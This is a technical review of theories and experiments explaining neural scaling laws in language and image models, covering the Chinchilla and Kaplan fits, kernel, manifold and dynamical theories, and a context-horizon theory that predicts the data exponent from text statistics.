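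Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model, which makes short runs look worse than they should. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, changing the schedule barely moved the exponent. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found several causes. It first reproduced one of Kaplan and colleagues' fits, with an exponent near 0.88. Counting the compute in the model's last layer, which is about as large as the embedding table, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up at the start of training then lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser for each model size lowered it to 0.52.

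The counting error seems well established, because three separate teams found a large effect. The third team, Barkeshli and colleagues, recovered both answers from models with only two layers, without changing the schedule. They suggest that the schedule and other settings may matter more in deeper models, which would explain why the other two accounts differ.

### Is it the right formula?

In the Chinchilla formula, doubling the data removes the same number of nats from a model with 100 million parameters as from one with 100 billion. Nobody has derived this independence for transformers, and Kaplan and colleagues' own formula for both variables didn't assume it:

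L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here N_c and D_c are the constants from their separate formulas, and the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested the additive formula on the reconstructed Chinchilla losses. For each of 20 random splits, they fitted it to 80% of the runs and predicted the other 20%. A small neural network, which is not restricted to a particular formula, had roughly half the additive formula's squared error on the unseen runs. They also fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size. These curves had about a sixth of the additive formula's squared error, and their α_D ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with an average of 0.41.

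That range should worry anyone trying to derive a single number, but it is weaker evidence than the neural network's result. Separate curves have many more adjustable constants, so they were bound to fit better, as Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge. If their errors are in nats, the typical error of the separate curves is about 0.009, roughly the accuracy of the reconstructed losses, so some of the variation in α_D could be noise. The practical advice also still holds, since the neural network's predictions imply that the best model size grows as C^0.48.

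*Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines separate exponents, like Chinchilla's, with an interaction, like Kaplan and colleagues'. On the full set of losses from Farseer, another family of models, its error within the fitted range was about half that of the additive formula. Far outside that range, which formula was more accurate depended on the runs and the version of the fit used.

*Neural Scaling Universality* instead simplifies the formula by fixing both exponents at one third, and the simplified formula still fits the Chinchilla and Farseer losses well. The replication's estimate of α_N is within one standard error of a third, and its estimate of α_D is within two. The Chinchilla data are therefore compatible with exponents of one third but don't confirm them, because slightly different exponents fit about as well.

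Exponents may also depend on more than the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with only 100 tokens of context and found an average α_N of 0.35, about the same as Chinchilla's. The average α_D, 0.51, and the fitted floor, 2.80 nats, were both higher than Chinchilla's, though a deeper model with more context could presumably lower that floor. When they switched to µP and also changed the context length and batch size, α_N rose to about 0.5. They call this result preliminary, but it is evidence against the Baidu researchers' view that better methods only lower the curve without changing its exponent.

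A two-layer model can't carry out many of the computations that an 80-layer model can, yet its loss falls with size at nearly the same rate. Correctly predicting α_N would therefore be weak evidence that a mechanistic account describes the right circuits in the larger model.

Extrapolation adds uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted power laws to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs and got different predictions from each. The curve bent in a way that suggests even smaller models than predicted might be best at very large budgets. They had only two large runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, to check their predictions against.

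### What a loss law leaves out

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers deliberately train some models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to use. The formula can still estimate the loss of such a model, but its data term has to hold at ratios well above those that mattered most for the original advice. Chinchilla's constants also come from runs that made less than one full pass through their data, so they don't measure how much a model gains from a second pass over the same text.

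A more basic limitation is that the loss is an average over all tokens. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's, but it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam-style tests in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The formula doesn't convert the first difference into the second or predict where the improvement will occur. A model can also improve on average without improving at everything. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, equally well in two, and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On another collection of 62 tasks, it did worse on four, again including two about mathematical or logical reasoning. Some of these small reversals may be chance.

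The choice of score can change the exponent even for the same networks. In the 2017 image experiments, the error rate fell with an exponent of 0.31 when only the network's first guess counted, and 0.49 when any of its top five guesses counted. So someone who derived α_D exactly would still need to show separately how each score depends on the loss.

The formula applies even less directly to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. D no longer counts tokens of existing text, and the aim is no longer to predict the next token. Researchers usually want to know how often the model succeeds, and a success rate can't exceed 100%. If the rate starts near zero, climbs and then levels off, its curve is S-shaped. A power law like Chinchilla's is steepest at the beginning, so it could match only the later part of that curve,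 and fitting the whole curve requires a different formula.

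## Is the power law inherited from the structure of the data?

Networks with very different architectures can have nearly the same scaling exponents, which suggests that the power law comes from the data. If text and images already contain a power law, a network could reproduce it just by learning the most important patterns first. Of the two oldest versions of this idea, one concerns the strengths of the patterns in the data and the other concerns the data's geometry.

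### Learning the strongest components first

Suppose the function that a model has to learn is a sum of components, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and component k adds k^−1.5 to the squared error until the model learns it. After learning the first P components, the model still has an error of

Σ k^−1.5 (over all k > P) ≈ ∫ k^−1.5 dk (from P to ∞) = 2P^−0.5

The error is 0.2 after 100 components and 0.02 after 10,000. In general, if the contribution of the k-th component falls as k^−a, the error after P components falls as P^−(a−1).

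This becomes a scaling law if the number of components learned grows in proportion to the data. Theorists can show that it does in the kernel regime, where a network's features stay fixed. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the average error of kernel regression on p examples. The components are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and each has an eigenvalue λ_k that measures how strongly the kernel favours it. Apart from a factor that is the same for every component, the fraction of component k's error that remains is

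(κ / (κ + λ_k))²

where κ is a threshold. Less than 1% of the error remains if λ_k is ten times κ, but 83% remains if it is a tenth of κ. For a model that fits its examples exactly, κ is the solution of

Σ λ_k / (λ_k + κ) = p

Each term in this sum is close to 1 if its component is far above the threshold and close to 0 if it is far below. The sum therefore roughly counts the components that the model has learned. It has to equal the number of examples, p, so p examples are enough to learn approximately p components.

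The threshold κ can also be understood as a penalty on large weights. Kernel ridge regression already includes such a penalty, and learning from a limited random sample has much the same effect as learning from unlimited data with the penalty raised to κ. The components that are still too weak to learn act like noise, which keeps κ above zero even without an added penalty. Physicists use the term renormalisation for adjusting a constant in this way to absorb the effect of random fluctuations. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) uses it to analyse power laws in a family of linear models.

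Spigler, Geiger and Wyart tested the tail formula on images in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019). The tasks were to separate odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset and to separate two groups of small photographs in the CIFAR10 dataset. They computed the kernel's components, measured how much each contributed to the labels, and added up the contributions beyond the nth. This predicted that the error of kernel regression would fall with exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR10. The measured exponents were about 0.4 and 0.1.

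The predictions are close, but when exponents are this small, a slight difference between them greatly changes the amount of data needed. Halving the error on CIFAR10 takes about 1,000 times as much data if the exponent is 0.1, and about 20,000 times as much if it is 0.07. It is more impressive that two different kernels gave nearly the same exponents, as they should if the exponent comes from the data. Bordelon and colleagues also found that their formula matched the error of an ordinary wide network trained on MNIST digits, as well as that of kernel regression.

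However, these calculations start from the measured components of labelled images. They convert one power law into another without explaining why images have the first one.

### Resolving a surface

Geometry offers a possible explanation. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start with a smooth function of d variables, each between 0 and 1. Cut this space into N small cubes with sides of length s, so that N = s^−d, and approximate the function in each cube by a linear one. The approximation misses only the function's curvature, so its error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d),

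L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions. If a network with N parameters can adjust about N linear pieces, α_N is about 4/d. In four dimensions, halving the side length s of each piece takes 16 times as many pieces and cuts the loss by a factor of 16, so the exponent is 1. In 40 dimensions, the same reduction in loss takes about a trillion times as many pieces, so the exponent is 0.1.

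Here d is the intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. Pictures of a clock face may have a million pixels each, but if only the time differs between them, they lie along a one-dimensional curve. Researchers can estimate d from the distances between neighbouring data points. In one dimension, half the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far as the nearest. In two dimensions a quarter of them do, and in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand do.

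A similar argument applies to data, because the distance from a new point to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). The dimension also affects how quickly the strengths of the components fall. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency below f grows as f^d, so the kth wave has a frequency of about k^(1/d). If a wave's strength falls as a power of its frequency, it also falls as a power of k, more slowly when d is large. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* uses this to relate the kernel's eigenvalues to the dimension of the data.

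Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and 4/α_N closely matched the dimension they measured in the trained networks' activations. When they replaced the squared error with the error to the power p, the exponent became 2p/d, as the argument predicts. The result for CIFAR10 also agreed with 4/d. For MNIST and two other image collections, the power laws were less clear. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* also reports a good match to 4/d in teacher-student tasks and a less clear one for standard image collections.

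The number 4 also depends on a hidden assumption that the function is smooth enough for linear pieces to work well. Spigler and colleagues instead derive an exponent of 2s/d for kernels, where s is roughly the number of times we can differentiate the function. If d were the number of pixels, s would have to be about 150 for both MNIST and CIFAR10 to match their measured exponents, which is hard to believe. From the distances between neighbouring images, they estimate that d is only about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR10, which makes s about 3 and 1.75. These values of s are much more plausible, but they are calculated from the measured exponents, so they can't be used to test those exponents.

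The dimension d depends on the network as well as the data. The value of 35 for CIFAR10 comes from the images themselves, but Sharma and Kaplan cite a measurement of about 8 in the final layer of a stronger image classifier. They also cite an exponent of about 0.5 for powerful networks on CIFAR10, which would match 4/d with d = 8. The comparison is imperfect because that exponent describes the error rate and comes from a separate study. If the comparison holds, a better network can have a larger exponent on the same images because it discards more irrelevant detail.

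The best evidence for the data's role comes from experiments that change the data. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* reports that grouping the 100 classes of an image dataset into fewer, broader ones left α_D about the same, while adding noise to the images strongly affected how the loss fell with data. The network seems to learn the structure of the images more than the particular labels.

### A poor fit to text

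Sharma and Kaplan also tested the theory on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model. They used Kaplan and colleagues' α_N of 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53. They measured a dimension of at least 90 using the final activations from 10,000 different texts. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, they measured about 7, so text may not have a single dimension. Their method for measuring dimension is also fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions.

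They count this as consistent with the theory because 4/d is strictly a lower limit on the exponent. A function may have a structure that makes it easier to learn. For example, if it is the sum of one function of three variables and another of six, a network can learn the two separately, and the exponent depends on six dimensions instead of nine. Their experiments confirmed this. Text could well have such a structure, but the theory allows any exponent above 0.044, so this agreement is only weak evidence for it.

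The exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit with no floor for irreducible loss, so it is probably much too low for the reducible loss. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 would make the mismatch worse, since it implies a dimension of about 12, far below 90.

### Which resource is the bottleneck?

Both theories describe the resolution-limited regime, in which one resource is scarce and the other is plentiful. The exponent of 1 in the variance-limited regime has a simpler explanation. As a model with 1,000 parameters is trained on more data, its parameters approach the values they would have with unlimited data, and the variance of the remaining random error falls as 1/D, as it does for any average. If the loss depends smoothly on the parameters, its distance from its limit also falls as 1/D. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* tested models of about this size on large datasets, and very wide networks on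 about 100 examples. The exponents for data and width were close to 1 across the datasets, architectures and types of loss tested.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* stresses that the two kinds of scaling occur together, not in separate regimes. One resource is always the bottleneck, and its exponent depends on the data and the model. The benefit of adding more of any other resource runs out with an exponent of 1.

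Kaplan and colleagues designed their combined formula to behave this way. The Chinchilla formula doesn't, since its data term falls as D^−α_D even when the model is the bottleneck. This may be because the Chinchilla models saw each token about once, so D also measured how long they trained, whereas the theories above assume that training has finished.

### Adding training time

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) solves a model in which training time, data and model size are all limited. The model's features are N random mixtures of the kernel's components, and gradient descent adjusts one weight for each mixture.

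Suppose the eigenvalues λ_k fall as k^−b. With plenty of data and parameters, gradient descent shrinks the error in component k as e^(−λ_k t). By time t, the model has learned the components with eigenvalues above about 1/t, which are roughly the first t^(1/b). If b is 2, learning 100 components takes about 10,000 units of time. In the example with contributions of k^−1.5, the loss then falls only as t^−0.25 with training time, although it falls as N^−0.5 with model size.

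Compute C is proportional to Nt, and the best allocation keeps the two parts of the loss in balance, which requires training time t to grow as N^b. Here b is 2, so model size N grows as C^(1/3) and training time as C^(2/3). Bordelon and colleagues see this as consistent with the move towards longer training of language models. But Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing model size and training time at the same rate, which would require b to be about 1. The theory normally assumes that b is greater than 1, so that the eigenvalues have a finite sum, and therefore has training time growing faster than model size.

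The model does reproduce other behaviours of real networks. Larger models learn faster, training repeatedly on the same data gradually opens a gap between training and test loss, and averaging several small models helps less than training a bigger one.

The best way to divide compute also depends on how hard the task is. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (Paquette and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possibilities into phases. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) explains that the loss is approximately a sum of four power laws. Two are the limits set by training time and model size, and the other two are temporary errors caused by the finite model and by random batches. The phases differ in which terms matter most when compute is divided optimally. On hard tasks, where the loss falls more slowly than 1/t, the limits set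 by time and model size dominate. On easier tasks, one or both of the temporary errors matter more. Real datasets usually look like hard tasks.

### When the features can change

All of these models have fixed features. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, the features adapt during training. On hard tasks, where the fixed-feature model's loss falls as t^−β with β below 1, feature learning raises the exponent from β to 2β/(1+β). An exponent of 0.25 becomes 0.4, and a very small exponent nearly doubles. On easier tasks, feature learning doesn't change the exponent.

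This happens because fitting a hard target requires ever larger weights. As in a deep linear network, growth in one layer speeds up learning in the other, so learning keeps accelerating. On an easy task the weights level off, and feature learning speeds up training only by a constant factor.

For the example with k^−1.5 and b = 2, the results are:

| | Fixed features | Changing features |
|---|---|---|
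| Loss against training time | t^−0.25 | t^−0.40 |
| Loss against model size | N^−0.50 | N^−0.50 |
| Best model size for compute C | C^0.33 | C^0.44 |
| Best loss for compute C | C^−0.17 | C^−0.22 |

Feature learning brings the best division of compute closer to equal growth. Because this model uses new examples at every step, its exponent in time is also its exponent in data. So feature learning raises α_D from 0.25 to 0.40 without any change in the data. β still comes from the data, but α_D can't be determined from the data without knowing how the network learns.

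The unchanged exponent in N is less informative, because it follows from the model's design. Training can reweight the N initial features but cannot create features outside their span. Without this restriction, even a model with N = 1 could fit the target perfectly, and there would be no scaling law in model size. A real network can presumably find new features, so its α_N might change too.

Bordelon and colleagues tested their predictions on nonlinear networks learning functions on a circle and on networks trained on images. Feature learning improved the exponents on hard tasks but not on easy ones, and the predicted loss was accurate in many cases. This is an improvement on fixed-feature theories, which earlier experiments had found to underestimate how fast the loss of such networks falls with compute.

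### Power laws in the weights

The power law may also be found inside the trained network. A weight matrix also has a spectrum, which measures how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. In trained networks this spectrum is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few directions are stretched far more than the rest. A common explanation is that correlations in the data have a heavy-tailed spectrum and the network acquires it during training.

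Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, object that if the power law were inherited from the data, different architectures trained on the same data should have similar power laws in their weights, and they don't. They propose a random-matrix model in which heavy tails have three sources: correlations in the data, less randomness late in training, and structure that the architecture imposes on the features. They also use the model to derive scaling laws.

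This is good evidence against simple inheritance of the weight spectra. It is weaker evidence about the loss, because networks with different weights could still have similar exponents, as the two Baidu architectures did. Barkeshli and colleagues' preliminary finding that α_N depends on the training settings is more direct evidence about the loss. Hodgkinson and colleagues also warn that other distributions can be indistinguishable from power laws in practice, so the weight spectra may be less universal than they look.

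### How close is this to a language model?

The main objection is that most of the solvable models are linear, have fixed features and minimise squared error, while a transformer learns its features and predicts tokens. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how such theories carry over to large language models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counts at least three distinct explanations of resolution-limited scaling, and notes that the geometric explanation was tested on small datasets.

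The difference in the loss is probably the easiest to address. Sharma and Kaplan point out that when a model's probabilities are close to the true ones, the extra cross-entropy behaves like a squared error. If a word has a true probability of 50%, predicting 60% adds 0.020 nats to the loss and predicting 55% adds 0.005, so halving the error quarters the extra loss. The argument is weaker for tokens that are almost certain, such as the second half of a long name. If the true probability is 100%, the extra loss is roughly proportional to the error itself.

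A linear theory may still describe what happens once a network has learned its features. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) derived an exact formula for a linear model's error and found that it matched learning curves on realistic data, including when the features came from a trained multi-layer network. But the formula can't predict the exponent of the training run that produced those features.

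Bordelon and colleagues defend linear models more modestly, on the grounds that they are simple enough to solve and already show many of the effects people want to explain. That is a good reason to study them, and they do show that a simple model can produce a power law in the loss. But they take the structure of the data as given, so the hardest part is still to identify the components of text and explain why their contributions fall as a power law.

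## Can the exponent be predicted from the statistics of text?

Cagnetta and colleagues ask how much of the preceding text a model can use, rather than dividing text into components. A model can learn from a little data that "the" often follows "of", but it needs far more to learn that a name at the start of a paragraph makes the same name more likely at the end. With more data, the model can use more distant words, which reduces its uncertainty about the next token. Their formula for α_D combines the rate at which the usable context grows with data and the rate at which uncertainty falls as that context grows.

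### How far back a model can look

Suppose "dragon" makes up 1% of the tokens in a collection of stories and "fire" makes up 2%. If the two words were unrelated, "dragon" followed ten tokens later by "fire" would occur at 0.02% of positions, but suppose the true figure is 0.05%. In 10,000 tokens we would expect to see the combination five times instead of twice, which could easily be luck. In a million tokens we would expect 500 instead of 200, which is too large a difference to be luck.

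The difference between the two percentages is the covariance of the pair. Cagnetta and colleagues calculate it for every pair in a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which gives one table for each distance n. Each table splits into modes, like the table of correlations in a deep linear network, and they use the strength of the strongest mode as the signal at that distance. This signal falls roughly as n^−β.

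The sampling noise in the table falls as D^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. The signal from distance n rises above the noise once n^−β is larger than a constant times D^(−1/2), which means that D has to exceed a constant times n^(2β). Solving for n gives the prediction horizon, the greatest distance from which a model can use tokens:

n*(D) ∝ D^(1/(2β))

### From the horizon to the exponent

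Let H_n be the uncertainty about the next token that remains for a perfect predictor who sees only the previous n tokens. Claude Shannon estimated a similar quantity in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, recount that his estimates kept falling up to about 100 letters of context. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that H_n approaches the irreducible loss E as a power law:

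H_n − E ∝ n^−γ

If a model uses the tokens within its horizon almost perfectly and ignores the rest, its loss is H_n at n = n*(D). Therefore

L(D) − E ∝ n*(D)^−γ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

and α_D = γ/(2β).

For example, γ = 0.3 and β = 0.9 give an exponent of 0.167. A hundred times as much data lengthens the horizon by a factor of 100^(1/1.8), or about 13. The reducible loss then falls to 13^−0.3, or about 46%, of its original value. A larger β would make the exponent smaller, because distant correlations would be harder to detect.

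The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use the tokens within its horizon. But a model might detect that a distant word matters long before it can use that word well. If the loss from this poor use falls as D^−δ, α_D is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β), so the text alone determines the exponent only if the model learns fast enough that δ is at least γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues expect δ to be smaller than this in shallow networks, kernel methods and models that simply count sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length.

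### The toy grammars behind the idea

The reason to think deep networks might learn fast enough comes from the random hierarchy model, a family of artificial grammars that *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced to study classification. To generate a sentence, we start with one hidden symbol and replace it with a pair of lower-level symbols, chosen at random from several equivalent pairs. We replace each new symbol in the same way until we reach tokens. English grammar works a little like this when a sentence divides into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, which then divide further.

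*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) applies the model to predicting the last token of a sentence. One grammar in the paper has three levels of rules, 32 symbols at each level and eight equivalent pairs for each symbol, so its sentences have eight tokens. Generating a sentence takes one choice of starting symbol and seven choices of pair, which allows 32 × 8⁷, or about 67 million, different sentences. A predictor that only counted sequences would have to be trained on nearly all of them.

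A network can do much better by discovering the hidden symbols. All the pairs that can come from the same hidden symbol have the same correlations with the last token, so the network can treat them as interchangeable. It can then repeat this one level up. It needs roughly enough examples to make the correlations measurable. By Cagnetta and Wyart's formula, that is about 340 for the token next to the last one, 22,000 for the previous three tokens, and 1.4 million for all seven. Each step requires 64 times as much data because the correlation is eight times weaker.

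When they trained transformers on this grammar, the loss fell in steps near the predicted amounts of data. When they shortened the context, the loss stopped falling at the corresponding step. They also examined convolutional networks (which apply the same small set of weights at every position) trained on a similar grammar with four levels. At about the predicted amounts of data, some layers began to represent a hidden symbol the same way, whichever of its equivalent pairs appeared in the sentence.

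In real language, tree structures vary and some rules are more common than others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) makes some rules much more common than others, and finds that for next-token prediction this changes the details of the learning curve but not its overall exponent. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) allows trees of varying shape and some ambiguity. In its classification task, the amount of data needed still depended on how much data it took to make the correlations measurable.

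Cagnetta and Wyart also tested the idea of a horizon on transformers that read Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia one character at a time. In Shakespeare, β was about 1.4. The amount of data at which a model stopped improving grew roughly as t^2.8, where t is the number of characters the model could see, and this matches the exponent of 2β that the theory requires. They still had to measure the exponent of the loss from the learning curves, whereas the newer theory can predict it because it adds γ.

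### The test on stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on subsets of TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They also trained LLaMA-style models on subsets of TinyStories. To make sure data was the bottleneck, they went through each subset at least eight times, tuned the settings for each size and checked whether larger models did better.

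They measured β by counting tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ, because even a huge collection of text contains most ten-token contexts only once. They estimated it from the trained models instead. A model's average loss after n tokens of context can't be lower than H_n, and at short contexts the losses approached a fixed curve as the training data grew. They fitted γ to that curve.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
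|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

The observed values are 95% confidence intervals for the slope of the learning curve, starting from the smallest datasets. They all overlap with the predicted range, but on TinyStories the slope gets smaller as larger datasets are included, and with 12 points the interval barely overlaps. We would expect this difference between the two datasets if exponents come from the text, but not if they are fixed, as *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes.

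Two matches with fairly wide margins would not be much evidence on their own. The learning curves for separate context lengths are a more demanding test, because the theory implies that they all have the same shape on different scales. With the TinyStories values, multiplying the amount of data by 4^1.76, or 11.5, and dividing the loss by 4^0.325, or 1.57, should turn the curve for 4 tokens of context into the curve for 16. In the GPT-2-style models, the rescaled curves for all context lengths collapsed onto roughly a single curve on both datasets. The collapse got visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its measured error.

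The LLaMA-style models are an exception, because their curves collapse best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply an α_D of 0.25, yet their overall learning curve still fits 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. It may not be serious, because they judged the collapse by eye, but it suggests that the theory can predict the right exponent even when the details of the mechanism are wrong.

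### Is γ a property of text?

Cagnetta and colleagues say that their theory has no free parameters, and indeed they never adjust γ or β to fit the learning curve. But estimating γ requires a well-trained model, so they can't yet predict the exponent from raw text alone. Their WikiText estimate is also fragile. They fitted γ to only three points, because only the losses at the shortest contexts had clearly settled. The correlations in WikiText decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the shorter distances to estimate β.

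Different architectures gave similar values of γ, which is the best reason to think that γ is a property of the text. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) later found in *What's in a Tree?* that several kinds of deep language model converged to the same H_n curve on TinyStories, up to 32 tokens of context. This supports the method, but it isn't an independent replication, because Cagnetta worked on both papers. The models could also all fail to learn the same regularities, and so agree on a value of H_n that is too high.

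The theory concerns the reducible loss, but Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both γ and the learning curves to the total loss, without subtracting the floor E. Their test is still meaningful because, if the loss equals H_n at the horizon, the slopes of the two total curves on logarithmic axes differ by the same factor of 2β whether or not there is a floor. But leaving out the floor can make both slopes too small, as it probably did for Kaplan and colleagues.

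Suppose E is 1 nat and H_n = 1 + 3n^−0.5. The uncertainty is 4 nats after one token of context, 2.5 after four and 1.75 after sixteen. Fitting a power law to these totals gives an exponent of about 0.30 instead of 0.5. With β = 0.9, the apparent α_D would be 0.17, while the exponent of the reducible loss would be 0.28. So the 0.185 and 0.141 can't be compared directly with the replication's 0.37 for Chinchilla, because the 0.37 was fitted with a floor and comes from single-pass training.

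Lufkin and colleagues measure how much the uncertainty falls each time the context doubles, so the floor E cancels in the subtraction. In the invented example, going from one token to two reduces the uncertainty by 0.88 nats, and going from two to four reduces it by 0.62. The ratio of these reductions is 0.71, or 2^−0.5, which gives the correct exponent of 0.5. They applied this method to 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents, using two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen3.5 models to estimate the uncertainty. The reduction per doubling fell as a power law over about three orders of magnitude of context length, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38. A second method gave exponents about 0.06 higher.

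These are close to the values of γ for TinyStories and WikiText, which is reassuring, although the texts are different and the contexts much longer. Lufkin and colleagues did not measure β or train models on different amounts of data, so they tested only half of the formula. They also found no single power law for computer code or for proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. In code, each doubling of the context helped about equally, up to roughly 1,000 bytes. There is therefore no obvious value of γ to put in the formula for code, which makes up a large part of many language models' training data.

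Ordinary web text may not follow a power law exactly either. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares four language models on such text and reports that, for the Llama and Qwen models, the uncertainty seems to fall faster than a power law at short contexts. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted γ in this range.

### Fast learning and larger models

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the assumption of fast learning on contexts of up to 12 tokens. For each context length, they looked at datasets at least ten times the size given by the horizon formula, so any further improvement should come from better use of tokens already within the horizon. The loss approached its limit with an exponent above 0.185 at every length, as the theory requires.

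However, they chose each limit to make the curve as straight as possible on logarithmic axes and subtracted it before measuring the slope. The 0.185 was obtained without subtracting a floor, so the comparison favours the theory. The test also provides little evidence about whether models quickly learn to use a word 1,000 tokens back.

The horizon may not be a strict limit for every architecture. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), which Cagnetta and colleagues cite, shows that convolutional networks can do better than the theory allows in the toy grammars. The networks' shared weights let them apply what they learn at one position to all the others. Nobody knows whether some architecture could gain a similar advantage on real text, but if one could, its α_D might be larger than γ/(2β).

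Extending the theory to commercial models requires a long extrapolation, because the horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. If the horizon were 30 tokens with 100 million training tokens, and β stayed at 0.9, it would be about 18,000 tokens with 10 trillion. That is within the range Lufkin and colleagues found for large models, which still benefit from context around 100,000 bytes away, or very roughly 25,000 tokens. But WikiText's correlations change after 32 tokens, so β may not stay the same. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) gives some support for a steady decline, finding that the influence of earlier text falls approximately as one over the distance in ten collections of text. However, influence in this sense is not the same quantity as the covariance behind β.

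The theory also doesn't predict α_N, because it assumes the model is large enough. Das and colleagues built a language model with separate controls for how far back it can look and how much it can represent. With the context fixed at 32 tokens, its loss kept falling as they increased its capacity. A model can therefore have a long horizon and still predict badly because it is too small.

*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies this limit in a model that sees only one previous token, so its horizon never changes. Enoch and Dohmatob give each token a fixed random list of numbers and vary the list's length, which limits how well the model can tell tokens apart. Assuming that the frequency of the kth most common token falls as a power of k, they derive how the loss depends on that length, and their formula closely matches experiments on two text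 datasets. This shows that token frequencies can produce a scaling law in model size even when the horizon is fixed. The formula doesn't give α_N for a transformer, which learns its own representations and reads many tokens at once.

### What the horizon says about a model's contents

If the theory is right, we can estimate from the amount of training data how far back in a text a model can use information, up to a constant that has to be measured. With β = 0.9, doubling that distance takes about 3.5 times as much data. The theory also suggests that models learn dependencies between nearby words before those between distant ones.

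The formula doesn't show which regularities the model has learned within that distance. The drop in uncertainty from 10 to 20 tokens of context could come from grammar, from the topic or from remembering a character's name, and H_n combines all of these. Two models could have the same horizon and the same loss while one is better at grammar and the other at names. In the random hierarchy model, researchers can check which hidden symbols a network represents because they wrote the rules, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for English.

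## Can power laws arise when the data contain none?

Most theories of scaling assume a power law in the data, for example in the strengths of its components or in the correlations between distant tokens. If a network's loss follows a power law even on data without one, those theories can't be the whole explanation.

Barkeshli and colleagues tested this by training models on random walks. They built a graph of 8,192 nodes and 53,292 edges by joining every pair of nodes with the same small probability, which gave each node about 13 neighbours. Each node is a token, and a training text lists the nodes a walker visits as it moves at random between neighbours. The next token depends only on the current one, so a model just has to learn which nodes are neighbours. Neither the token frequencies nor the move probabilities follow a power law, and correlations along a walk fade exponentially. The tokens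 also have no obvious underlying smooth surface that could be divided up, as geometric theories require.

Two-layer transformers trained on these walks still had power-law loss curves, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size (α_N) and about 0.75 for data (α_D). (Barkeshli and colleagues swap these subscripts, labelling each exponent by the quantity held fixed.) The best-fitting exponential curve had about 7 times the power law's squared error for model size and about 24 times for data.

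Counting how often each node follows each other node gives a loss that falls as 1/D, so an α_D of 1 would have been unsurprising. The transformers learned more slowly, needing about 2.5 times as much data to halve the reducible loss, compared with twice as much for counting. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because they trained the transformers in a single pass over the data, so less data also meant fewer training steps.

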